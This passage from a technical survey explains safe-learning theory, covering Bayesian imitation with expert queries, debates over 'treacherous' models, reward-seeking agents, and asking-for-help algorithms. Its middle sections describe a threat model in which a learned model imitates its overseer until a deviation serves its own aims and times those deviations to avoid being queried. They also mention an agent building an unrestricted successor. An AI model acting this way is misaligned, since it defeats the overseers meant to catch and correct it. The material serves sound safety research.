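Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she specifies which of four features the restaurant should have: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. She varies her choices by intuition and could not write down the probabilities. In the simulation, each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give 12 probabilities, so the learner has 3¹² = 531,441 models of the agent.

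A client quits if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own. One recommendation that lacks a feature the client always wants is enough to make the client quit. The agent herself rarely loses a client.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the learner made 487 ± 53 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. Requests arrive at three steps in eight, so it queried the expert on roughly 4% of them. The learner could still be cautious after many steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model assigned a probability of 0.22 to one recommendation for the second client, but another model in the top set assigned it 0.11, so the learner used 0.11.

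The theorems explain little of this success. The 17 actions are the 16 combinations of features and doing nothing. With a uniform prior, s is 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12), or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of cubes over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768, so the first theorem doesn't usefully limit queries until the run reaches about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The third theorem gives a limit below 1 only for events whose probability under the agent is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

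The second theorem is much more informative because α/w is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ here, so the true model almost certainly stays in the top set. As long as it does, the learner never omits a feature that a client always wants when it acts without the agent. The low number of queries is an experimental result from a small problem in which the true model was available from the start.

### Realizability and the choice of α

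Agreement between models is reassuring only if one of them is right. Suppose a driver always pulls over for ambulances, but none of the learner's models includes this habit. They all predict that the driver will carry on, so the learner carries on without asking and gets no answer that could correct it. Realizability, the assumption that the expert's true policy is among the learner's models, rules out this failure.

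Cohen and colleagues call the assumption infeasible in many real settings, since a computational model will never match a person exactly. They suggest, but have not proved, that a close approximation might be enough. If the best model in the class makes a bad event unlikely, the learner may too.

Enlarging the class makes realizability more plausible, but it spreads the prior weight over more models. A smaller w requires a smaller α, and both changes increase s. If α stays at a hundredth of w, halving w makes s about 16 times larger.

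The learner can raise the true model's weight by first watching the expert. If, at each step, half the remaining weight belongs to models that predict the wrong action, 20 steps raise the true model's weight by a factor of up to a million. But if each wrong model makes only one mistake, each at a different step, then each step eliminates only one model. Cohen and colleagues consider both cases and acknowledge that the worst-case bound is a weakness.

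They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but w is unknown and they have no general method for estimating it. The danger of a bad estimate came up in a debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where the paper's first author had presented an early version of the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021).

Koen Holtman imagined ten billion equally likely models that all behave perfectly until a certain moment, when every model except the true one predicts an action that kills the expert. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so there is a one-in-a-million chance that it includes the true one. The theorem does not apply, because α/w is a million and the guaranteed probability is negative. An α below one in ten billion would keep every model in the set and prevent the expert's death.

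Cohen replied that the learner removes models once they predict incorrectly. Holtman answered that this correction comes too late. A dead expert responds to every query by doing nothing, so the learner ends up imitating inaction. Convergence over time is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the true model in the set from the start.

### The debate over treacherous models

Holtman's example is an extreme case of the problem Cohen's post was meant to solve. Some AI safety researchers worry that training could select a model with aims of its own, which imitates the expert until a wrong action would serve those aims. They call this a treacherous turn. If the true model is in the top set, the other model's wrong prediction will conflict with the true model's, making a query to the expert likely.

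Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many queries this would take. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he describes N models, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different wrong model fails to predict the correct action, and the rest predict it. With 1,000 models, the learner sees roughly the same split at every decision, with one model against the other 999. It cannot tell whether that one is the true model, so it has to ask at all 1,000 decisions.

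Cohen agreed that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/w in the worst case, and that his own bound was worse. He considered this case unrealistic because most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early and quickly lose their weight. The important quantity is then the weight of the treacherous models relative to that of the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched an algorithm that uses this ratio. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all harmful models together have at most ε. For two possible actions, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving models behind each. It acts if one side leads by more than ε, since the harmful models could not have produced such a lead, or if the other side has no weight left. Otherwise it asks. For an expert who always gives the same answer, this takes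 on the order of

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

queries. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁴, and ignoring constants, that is about 110 queries instead of a million.

Christiano accepted this solution for predictable experts, but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a realistic model is a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen expected the opposite. He argued that a treacherous model has to predict what the expert would do and also compute when to deviate, so the honest part alone should be simpler. Christiano objected that part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a longer one.

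Cohen also argued that treacherous models would tend to deviate from the expert at the same few valuable moments, so a single query could eliminate many of them. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid moments when the learner was likely to query the expert. Neither had a proof, and the number of queries depends heavily on who is right.

A separate objection was that nobody trains models this way. Evan Hubinger first thought that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah pointed out that Cohen had treated the process that selects models as Bayesian, and that the selected models could still be treacherous. Hubinger withdrew that criticism but still thought most of the danger came from the difference between this process and ordinary neural network training, which produces one network instead of a ranked list of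 models.

Kosoy suggested training several networks from random starting points and comparing their predictions. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave similarly, and Vlad Mikulik similarly worried that all the top models might share an error. Cohen agreed that this could happen in an ensemble, but said his claim was only about idealized Bayesian reasoning.

The travel agency example does not resolve this objection, because its half a million models are unusually easy to handle. Their weights separate into 12 features with three possible values each, so the computer has to track only 36 numbers. No such shortcut exists for the set of all linear-time programs.

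Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee would not cover every danger. Kosoy noted that a harmful model might act through the physical side effects of the computation rather than its predictions. Christiano asked whether waiting for the expert is always safe, and whether many such systems might all stop at once.

In a later paper, Cohen and Hutter argue more generally that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine that takes control of the learner.

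### Seeking reward without breaking precedent

An imitator can at best do as well as its expert. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, earlier applied similar caution to a learner that seeks reward and can outperform the expert, whom they call a mentor. This learner needs models of the world as well as of the mentor. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from the history so far. The learner's class of world-models must contain the true one, which is a stronger realizability assumption than the imitator needs.

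The learner takes the most probable world-models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst of these models and chooses the plan with the highest score. To decide whether to ask, it also draws one world-model and one model of the expert at random, according to their weights. It lets the expert take the step if the expected reward under this pair exceeds its own plan's score by a random margin, or if that score is zero.

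Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the expert and that the probability that it queries the expert tends to zero. They give no rate for either result.

The safety result depends on which world-models are in the class. For any event that has never happened, such as the car leaving the road, the class contains a model that matches the true world until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data cannot favour the true model over this one, because both have made the same predictions. If the learner considers this model, any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner chooses another plan or hands control to the expert.

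The designer does not have to describe the event, but a program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the learner ever causes the event for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is the prior weight of the zero-reward model divided by w. If c × w is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 to bring the limit down to 1%.

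This guarantee is weaker than the imitator's because it restricts only who takes the final step toward an event, and the learner may have taken most of the steps before it. Suppose the expert chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. The learner comes to favor heads, whatever the value of β, so an observer will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is biased. This would have been unlikely with the expert always in control. The safety theorem can still hold, because the expert may make the flip that convinces the observer. Similarly, the learner could drive a car to the edge of a cliff before the expert drives it over.

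### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this design and adds rates. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the learner has, by its own beliefs, little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

The learner normally follows the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all its world-models instead of taken from the worst. It hands control to an expert in two cases:

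- The expected value of its best plan is −1 or less. An expert then takes the next step.
- A random draw calls for exploration. At step t this has probability t^(−1/3), and an expert chosen at random then acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount on later rewards.

With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever lowers the expected value to −1, even if every other outcome earns the maximum reward.

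Ebtekar and Cohen measure the learner's regret by counting the steps at which its expected future reward falls short of the best expert's by at least ε, leaving out experts whom the learner very rarely samples. For any small ε above zero, this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, so the learner is competitive at almost all steps in the long run.

Handovers to the experts can take a very long time to become rare. At γ = 0.99, random exploration alone leaves the experts in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth, which takes more than six years to reach at five decisions a second. The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit of L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), however long the run. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a true world-model of 100 bits, this limit is about seven million steps.

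The safety theorem measures novelty by *stopping complexity*. This is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it arrives and halts at exactly the present moment. "Stop when the car first leaves the road" is a short program if leaving the road is easy to recognise, so that moment counts as highly novel. An ordinary moment on a familiar road has no such short description. For an event that a program of K bits can recognise, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

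L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the learner never causes the event until an expert has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on the event. Unlike the 2020 result, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on the complexity of the environment. The protection fades if the event recurs, since each repetition makes it less novel.

Ignoring C, L must double for each extra bit it takes to recognise an event. An event that takes 20 bits needs an L of about a million. The bound on performance contains L², so it then gives no useful limit until the run is more than 10³⁸ steps long. A program that recognises a collision from camera images would need far more than 20 bits, and at 1,000 bits L has about 300 digits.

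Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested the agent, and its ideal form is not computable, though they hope neural networks can approximate it. They also acknowledge that the agent avoids new events, good or bad, so it may miss improvements that no expert has shown it. The agent might even build a successor without its restrictions, and an expert who took over later might be unable to stop that successor.

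The guarantee also assumes the experts never cause the bad event themselves, even in situations the learner created. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how often experts can meet this requirement.

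## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

No learner can be sure of avoiding catastrophe by itself in a world it knows nothing about. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The learner starts by choosing between two actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the learner can't tell which is which. For a car, this could be a fork in thick fog, where one branch is the road and the other ends at a cliff. If the learner turns left with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q when the road is on the left and q when the road is on the right. One of these is at least one half. More experience can't help, because the learner gains it only by making the choice.

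Caution alone does not solve the problem either. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the learner gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action a, while action b traps it in a state where the reward is always 0. A learner that never tries b does perfectly here, but if the two actions are swapped, its first action traps it.

Most learning theory rules out such traps by assuming that the learner can start again after each episode or that every state can be reached from every other. Some definitions of regret miss the problem because they compare the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner reaches. After a car drives off the cliff, all actions are equally useless, so the learner incurs no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because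 they keep exploring.

A learner can also ask for help after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the learner can call a person to reset the system, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object out of reach. A person can put the object back but can't undo a car crash. If a mistake can't be undone, the learner has to ask before it acts.

### Surviving a whole run

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Let g(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the current step if the learner takes action a in state s, given that none has happened so far. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these values over all T steps. If the learner has a 99.99% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 37%.

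The learner's excess risk is the product for the expert's actions minus the product for the learner's actions, both calculated on the states the learner reaches. It measures how much less safely the learner acts than the expert would. If the expert would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over these states, a learner with no excess risk has the same 1% chance.

Online learning usually aims for the average regret per step to fall to zero, which is too weak a goal when mistakes can be catastrophic. A learner that makes √T mistakes in T steps meets this goal, and over 1,000,000 steps it errs on 1,000, or 0.1%. But if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the learner survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* excess risk to approach zero as T grows, while the share of steps on which the learner asks for help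 also approaches zero. Risk still builds up during any single run, but a designer who plans a longer run must be able to choose settings that make its total excess risk smaller.

The learner never observes g. A driver who gets round a bend safely learns that no crash happened, but not whether the chance of one was 1% or 30%. The learner therefore gets all its information about safety from the expert's answers.

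### Why asking rarely can mean almost certain failure

Some assumption must connect an answer in one state to other states, or the learner would have to ask everywhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If the expert's action in state s′ is expert(s′), then using that action in state s instead of the expert's own choice there changes the survival chance by at most L times the distance between the two states:

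|g(s, expert(s)) − g(s, expert(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

With L = 0.01 per metre, an answer from a state two metres away costs at most two percentage points of safety.

This assumption alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose share of queried steps falls to zero, there are cases where its excess risk approaches 1. The expert never causes a catastrophe in these cases, so the learner is almost certain to cause one. The result holds even if the states are random points on a line, there are only two actions, and the learner knows L and every state in advance.

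The construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action is also safe at the section's edges, but its chance of survival falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about the neighbouring sections.

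Suppose T = 1,000,000, f = 10,000 and L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each section contains about 100 of the run's states, so the learner takes the wrong action in roughly 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f), or 0.000025, so the learner's chance of surviving the run is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

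The number of sections must be between the number of queries and T. With too few sections, the learner could ask for help in every one. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that a learner could be wrong at every step and still survive with a probability of about 78%. If queries become a vanishing share of steps as T grows, a number between the two always exists, and the total risk grows without limit.

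### A default learner and a test of familiarity

The impossible cases need an expert whose policy can change arbitrarily from section to section, and ever more sections as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues exclude such experts by assuming that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. They allow two versions of this assumption:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the states are *σ-smooth*. This means that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution.
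- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses every state can force on the best possible learner. The states can then be arbitrary.

If the expert brakes whenever the distance falls below an unknown threshold, the class of possible braking rules has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always pick a distance within the range that is still uncertain. If the threshold must be a whole number of centimetres below ten metres, ten halvings of the range are enough to find it, so the Littlestone dimension is finite.

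Learnability limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization can limit the harm from each. Without a limit on harm, the problem is impossible even with a finite VC dimension and smooth states. If every departure from the expert's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid mistakes entirely.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, here called the default, with a test of familiarity:

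```
Ask when unfamiliar, in state s
    a ← default(s)
    if the memory has no state within ε of s where the expert answered a
        execute expert(s)
        add (s, expert(s)) to the memory
    else
        execute a
    with probability k/T
        ask for expert(s), if not already known, and train the default on it
```

This learner only has to measure distances between states to decide when to ask, whereas the Bayesian imitator in the previous section asks when its models disagree. Unlike a query rule based purely on novelty, it also requires the expert's answer in the nearby state to match the action the default now proposes.

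Suppose the state is the distance to the car in front in slow traffic. The expert rolls forward at four metres or more and brakes below that, but the default wrongly uses a limit of three metres. The memory is empty, ε is one metre, and no training questions happen to come up.

| Step | Distance | Default's proposal | Nearest state with that answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 m | Roll | None | Asks; expert rolls |
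| 2 | 5.2 m | Roll | 4.6 m, so 0.6 m away | Rolls alone |
| 3 | 2.5 m | Brake | None | Asks; expert brakes |
| 4 | 3.4 m | Roll | 4.6 m, so 1.2 m away | Asks; expert brakes |
| 5 | 3.8 m | Roll | 4.6 m, so 0.8 m away | Rolls alone, wrongly |

At step 4, the state at 2.5 metres is only 0.9 metres away, but the expert braked there, so it provides no evidence that rolling is safe. A test that ignored the expert's answers would have allowed the default action. At step 5, the learner makes a mistake that the test does not catch. With L = 0.01 per metre, local generalization limits the risk added by rolling to at most 0.8 percentage points.

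### How the rates come about

The random training questions reduce the number of mistakes the default makes, and the familiarity questions limit the harm from those that remain. In *Safe Learning*, Plaut and colleagues derive the excess risk from the product of these two effects.

If the default could see the expert's answer at every step, its mistakes would number on the order of v log T + 1/σ, where v is the VC dimension. It sees only k answers, spread randomly over T steps, which multiplies this by about T/k. Each mistake that passes the familiarity test costs at most Lε. The total added risk is therefore on the order of

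Lε × (T/k) × (v log T + 1/σ).

A smaller ε reduces this risk but makes more states unfamiliar. For states described by n numbers, covering a region of width W takes on the order of (W/ε)ⁿ familiarity questions for each action. The count is a little higher than a simple covering argument suggests, because an answer can be close to an earlier one of the same kind, as at step 4 above. This happens only when the default was wrong, so the limit on the default's mistakes also limits these extra questions.

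Setting ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) gives, up to constants and logarithms:

- queries on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))
- excess catastrophe risk on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)).

Dividing the number of queries by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)) again, so the fraction of steps that use a query falls at the same rate as the risk. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per state, n | ε at T = 1,000,000 | Share of steps queried at T = 1,000,000 | Run length for a 1% share |
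|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 0.03 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Describing the position, speed and heading of a car and one other vehicle already takes about ten numbers. At five decisions a second, a million steps take about 56 hours, and the expert would answer at roughly half of them. A run of 10⁴⁴ steps is impossible in practice. The large ε in the last row is also a concern because, if each number ranges from 0 to 1, an answer counts as relevant even when one number has changed by more than a quarter of its range.

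Most of the expert's effort goes into training the default. With n = 1, a million steps require about 32,000 training questions but only about 1,000 familiarity questions, again ignoring constants. The proof doesn't account for some of the safety that training questions could offer, because when the learner asks one in a familiar state, it takes the default's action even though it has just asked for the expert's.

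The omitted factors can be large. With L, v and σ all equal to 1, the bracket v log T + 1/σ is about 15 at a million steps. Including it raises the risk figure for n = 1 from 3% to 47%, before counting any constant from the proof. For the product of survival chances, *Safe Learning* measures the gap as a difference of logarithms, and the bound is also divided by the smallest survival chance any action can have. The rates describe how risk falls as runs get longer, but don't guarantee that a particular machine will be safe on a particular run.

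The 2024 version of *Avoiding Catastrophe* uses different settings, which increase the number of queries but reduce risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, queries grow at a rate of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and excess risk shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/(2n+1)). For n = 1 and a million steps, this means querying on about 10% of steps, with an excess risk of about 1%.

### From survival to full reward

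A parked car is safe but doesn't reach its destination. Excess risk has another limitation, because its calculation considers the expert's actions only in states the learner has reached. If the learner drives into an empty desert where no action is dangerous, its excess risk is zero, even though the expert would have reached the destination.

*Safe Learning* closes both gaps. It compares two separate runs from the same start, one by the expert and one by the learner, and adds up the reward in each. If the expert enters Heaven and the learner enters Hell, the learner's regret is about T, as it should be. Plaut and colleagues reach a guarantee for this comparison through a chain of three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

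1. *From constant feedback to occasional feedback.* Take any learner that works when it sees the correct answer after every step. Run it only on the answers to k random questions. Its expected mistakes grow by a factor of about T/k.
2. *From cheap mistakes to dangerous ones.* Add the familiarity test, so that no mistake costs more than Lε in safety.
3. *From safety to reward.* Keep the same algorithm. If its total excess risk is at most R for every possible survival function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R.

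The last step works because the learner's behaviour does not depend on g, so a single run satisfies the bound for every suitable g, including those unrelated to survival. For example, let g be the probability that the car will be in some chosen region an hour from now if the learner takes this action and the expert drives from then on. Replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time, as in the proof of DAgger's bound, shows that the learner's probability of ending up in that region is at most R below the expert's. Since this holds for every region, the learner's states have almost the same distribution as the expert's.

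Regret then has two parts. The learner may be in worse states than the expert, which adds at most R at each of T steps, or TR in total. It may also take worse actions in the states it is in, which adds at most another R. A car that parks for safety cannot meet the condition in step 3, because its gap would be large for the g that measures arrival at the destination.

Multiplying R by T turns a total risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) into a regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, that regret is about 32,000 out of a maximum reward of one million. The regret per step and the share of queried steps both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee without resets when the number of states is unlimited and some are inescapable.

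The factor T comes from assuming that one mistake ruins every later step, the same pessimistic assumption that made the cloning bound quadratic. The assumption fits this problem because a catastrophe does have that effect.

### Guarantees for a limited number of states

Earlier results need no measure of similarity, but they limit the number of states. Kosoy's learner also starts with a finite list of M hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the expert behaves. At regular intervals, the learner draws one hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every surviving hypothesis gives the expert some chance of taking that action. If not, the expert acts instead. After each observation, the learner updates the probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

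This check works because Kosoy assumes that the expert never enters a trap, so any action the expert might take is safe. The expert must also take the best action with at least some minimum probability, but may otherwise perform badly. The learner can therefore end up much better than its expert, while the learner in *Safe Learning* aims only to match its own. However, the assumption rules out even extremely rare fatal mistakes by the expert. If a driver has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning off a cliff road, the check would allow the learner to make that turn because the driver might make it.

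Kosoy's bounds use a discount γ instead of a fixed run length, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of T. The bound on regret is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−3/4), and the bound on handovers is on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, γ = 0.999999 gives a regret of about 32,000 out of a possible million, with about 32 handovers. But the ignored constants include a factor that grows at least as fast as M^1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply both bounds by 1,000 or more. The regret bound is then no lower than the maximum possible regret unless 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 10¹².

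Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the learner ask for a different form of help. It specifies a policy and is shown what would happen if that policy ran. For a large class of problems with traps, they prove a regret on the order of √T over T steps, with only about log T steps of these trial runs. Ignoring constants, a million steps would mean a regret of about 1,000 and about 14 steps of trial runs. But for a physical machine, trial runs require an accurate simulator or a second machine to risk.

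Plaut and colleagues object that these bounds depend on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both regret and trial runs grow in proportion to T. The results of Kosoy and of Maillard and colleagues also assume a finite number of states, so a learner can eventually ask about each one. A car with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it has to reuse answers from similar states, which brings back the dependence on n.

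### A usable measure of similarity

The learner in *Safe Learning* does not need to know L or see the numbers that describe a state. It needs only the correct distance to the nearest relevant answer. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem.

The paper's example concerns spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 millimetres is normally about as dangerous as one of 3 millimetres. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone violates local generalization, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart. Choosing such a measure requires either knowledge of the jump or luck.

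Distance is harder to use when the states are camera images. A child's foot behind a parked van changes only a handful of pixels, so the image is very close to a remembered one without the foot, and the learner drives on without asking. Fresh snow changes almost every pixel, so it causes needless questions, as it does under the doubt rule. Local generalization can still hold in pixel space if L is enormous, but the risk bound is then too large to be useful.

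### An expert who answers in time

As with a veto, the expert's answer must arrive before the learner acts, so a human is too slow to be the expert for a car at speed. The model also leaves out any wait while the expert helps another machine.

The expert in the model follows a fixed policy that gives one action for each state. A driver who passes a bollard sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right does not follow such a policy, so the limit on the default's mistakes is no longer guaranteed. The learner must also observe everything that affects the expert's choice. For example, a learner without a microphone cannot reproduce the answers of a driver who brakes at a siren.

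The guarantee is relative to the expert, so it provides little safety when the expert is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no expert can do a task with almost no risk, it may be better not to use a learner for it.

### A learnable expert

Realizability is as demanding here as it is for the Bayesian imitator. The smoothness condition also causes difficulty when the states come from a moving machine, such as a car, because its next position is close to its present one. If the car can be anywhere on a one-kilometre road but moves to within a known one-metre stretch at each step, σ is at most 0.001. Then 1/σ is at least 1,000, and for n = 1 and a million steps the bound on excess risk is far above 1.

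Assuming a finite Littlestone dimension removes the need for the smoothness condition, but it excludes even the simple braking rule unless the designer rounds the rule's distances. Rounding makes the policy class easier to learn, but it also makes realizability, the assumption that the class contains the expert's policy, harder to satisfy.

Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a list fine enough to approximate the whole class. With a VC dimension of 10 and a precision of one in a million, the standard upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁷⁶. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their learner begins with no data and has to cover the whole space by asking. They expect that an initial set of recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions, but they have not worked out by how much.

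### When nobody can be asked

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026; first released in October 2025) removes the expert and lets the learner safely do nothing. In each state, the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The existing policy works well in one familiar state, and distance from that state measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. The learner sees a noisy reward after committing and learns nothing from abstaining.

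They prove two impossibility results, which concern opposite ways a learner can fail. The first applies to a learner that commits before considering how unfamiliar the state is. Suppose the state is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, a learner that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret from that step alone. Waiting for a fixed number of steps first, or committing with a fixed probability, does not help. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, so the result applies to them.

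The other result uses the Heaven or Hell problem again. Suppose every state lies at distance T, and committing always earns 1 in one possible world but 1 − LT in another. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment in the bad world loses 999, while a learner that never commits gives up 1,000 in the good world. No learner can keep its regret small in both worlds, because if all states are far from anything familiar, it can't find out which world it is in without risking a large loss.

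Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only where a mistake would be affordable. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar state and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the region into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each. It commits in a cube until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful, then abstains there for good. If the states are independent draws from one fixed distribution, regret is on the order of

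T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

leaving out factors for L and the noise. The last term counts the opportunities lost by abstaining outside the trusted region.

This regret grows more slowly than T, but the logarithms delay any benefit. For n = 1 and a million steps, the first term alone is about 1.9 million, whereas a learner that abstained throughout would lose at most one million. Ignoring constants, the first term drops below T only after about 25 million steps.

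Unlike the learner with an expert, the algorithm also needs to know L and the noise level. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is for a program that can decline to answer but not for a car in the fast lane. The learner still finds out that a cube is harmful by doing harm there. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only relative to the length of the run, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. Their guarantee does not cover states the learner can never escape, which they leave to future work.

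## What safety costs in expert effort

Having an expert take over often during training can prevent many failures, but it takes more of the expert's time than letting the learner act mostly alone. Most mathematical results on this trade-off cover only the number of labels needed for a good final policy. That number depends on whether one counts whole demonstrations or individual labels, and on how bad a single mistake can be.

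### Counting whole demonstrations

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that cloning can do much better than its H² penalty suggests. They assume realizability and, in the simplest case, an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Let B be the number of candidate policies, R the highest total reward in an episode and n the number of demonstrations. Apart from a constant factor, the cloned policy's reward falls short of the expert's by at most

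R × log B / n.

A simple learner that keeps only the candidates matching every demonstration shows why. A candidate that disagrees with the expert at some point in 20% of drives has a 0.8¹⁰⁰ chance, about one in five billion, of matching 100 demonstrations. If log B is 20, there are about 485 million candidates, and the chance that any candidate this bad survives is below 10%. So the surviving candidates probably disagree with the expert in fewer than 20% of drives. Each such drive loses at most R, so the average loss is at most 20% of R.

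This argument avoids the usual penalty for covariate shift because it counts drives instead of steps. The learner and expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the share of drives with a disagreement is the same whichever is driving. The older analysis bounded the share of wrong *steps* at about log B / n, then allowed for each wrong step to fall in a different drive, which added a factor of H.

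Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, even if it can question the expert throughout training and mistakes are easy to correct. Their proof uses a task in which the state never changes during an episode. For example, if one drive in 100 takes place entirely in fog, there is a 37% chance that the learner sees no fog in 100 drives. It then cannot find out which headlights the expert uses in fog, even if it is allowed to ask, because it never reaches a foggy state to ask about.

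Interaction can still reduce the number of demonstrations if the learner has a separate policy for each step, as in forward training. With 1,000 steps and a separate set of candidates for each, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is 1,000 times larger. Cloning multiplies this logarithm by R, while a version of DAgger multiplies it by the recovery cost κ, which may be much smaller. But nearly all practical systems use the same policy at every step.

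If the expert's answers vary, the worst-case bound rises to about R × √(log B / n), and interaction again brings no general improvement. With R = 1,000, log B = 20 and n = 100, the bound is about 447 instead of 200. This bound assumes the learner only has to do as well as the noisy expert. Sekhari and colleagues found a much larger benefit from interaction because their learner tries to avoid the expert's mistakes by copying the expert's most likely action.

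Foster and colleagues varied the episode length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The cloned policy's loss, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow as episodes got longer. They caution that the theory may not account for practical problems, such as the expert's policy not being among the candidate policies.

### Counting single labels

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reach a different conclusion by counting single labels. A demonstration of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 labels, whereas an interactive learner can ask for just one. Their algorithm, STAGGER (short for State-wise DAgger), works as follows:

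1. Run the current policy for an episode. At each step, it draws one candidate according to the candidates' weights and takes that candidate's action.
2. Pick one state from the episode at random and ask the expert to label it.
3. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the expert's answer.
4. Repeat until the learner has N labels.

The finished policy picks one of the N training policies at random at the start of each episode. For an expert who always gives the same answer, its expected loss is at most about

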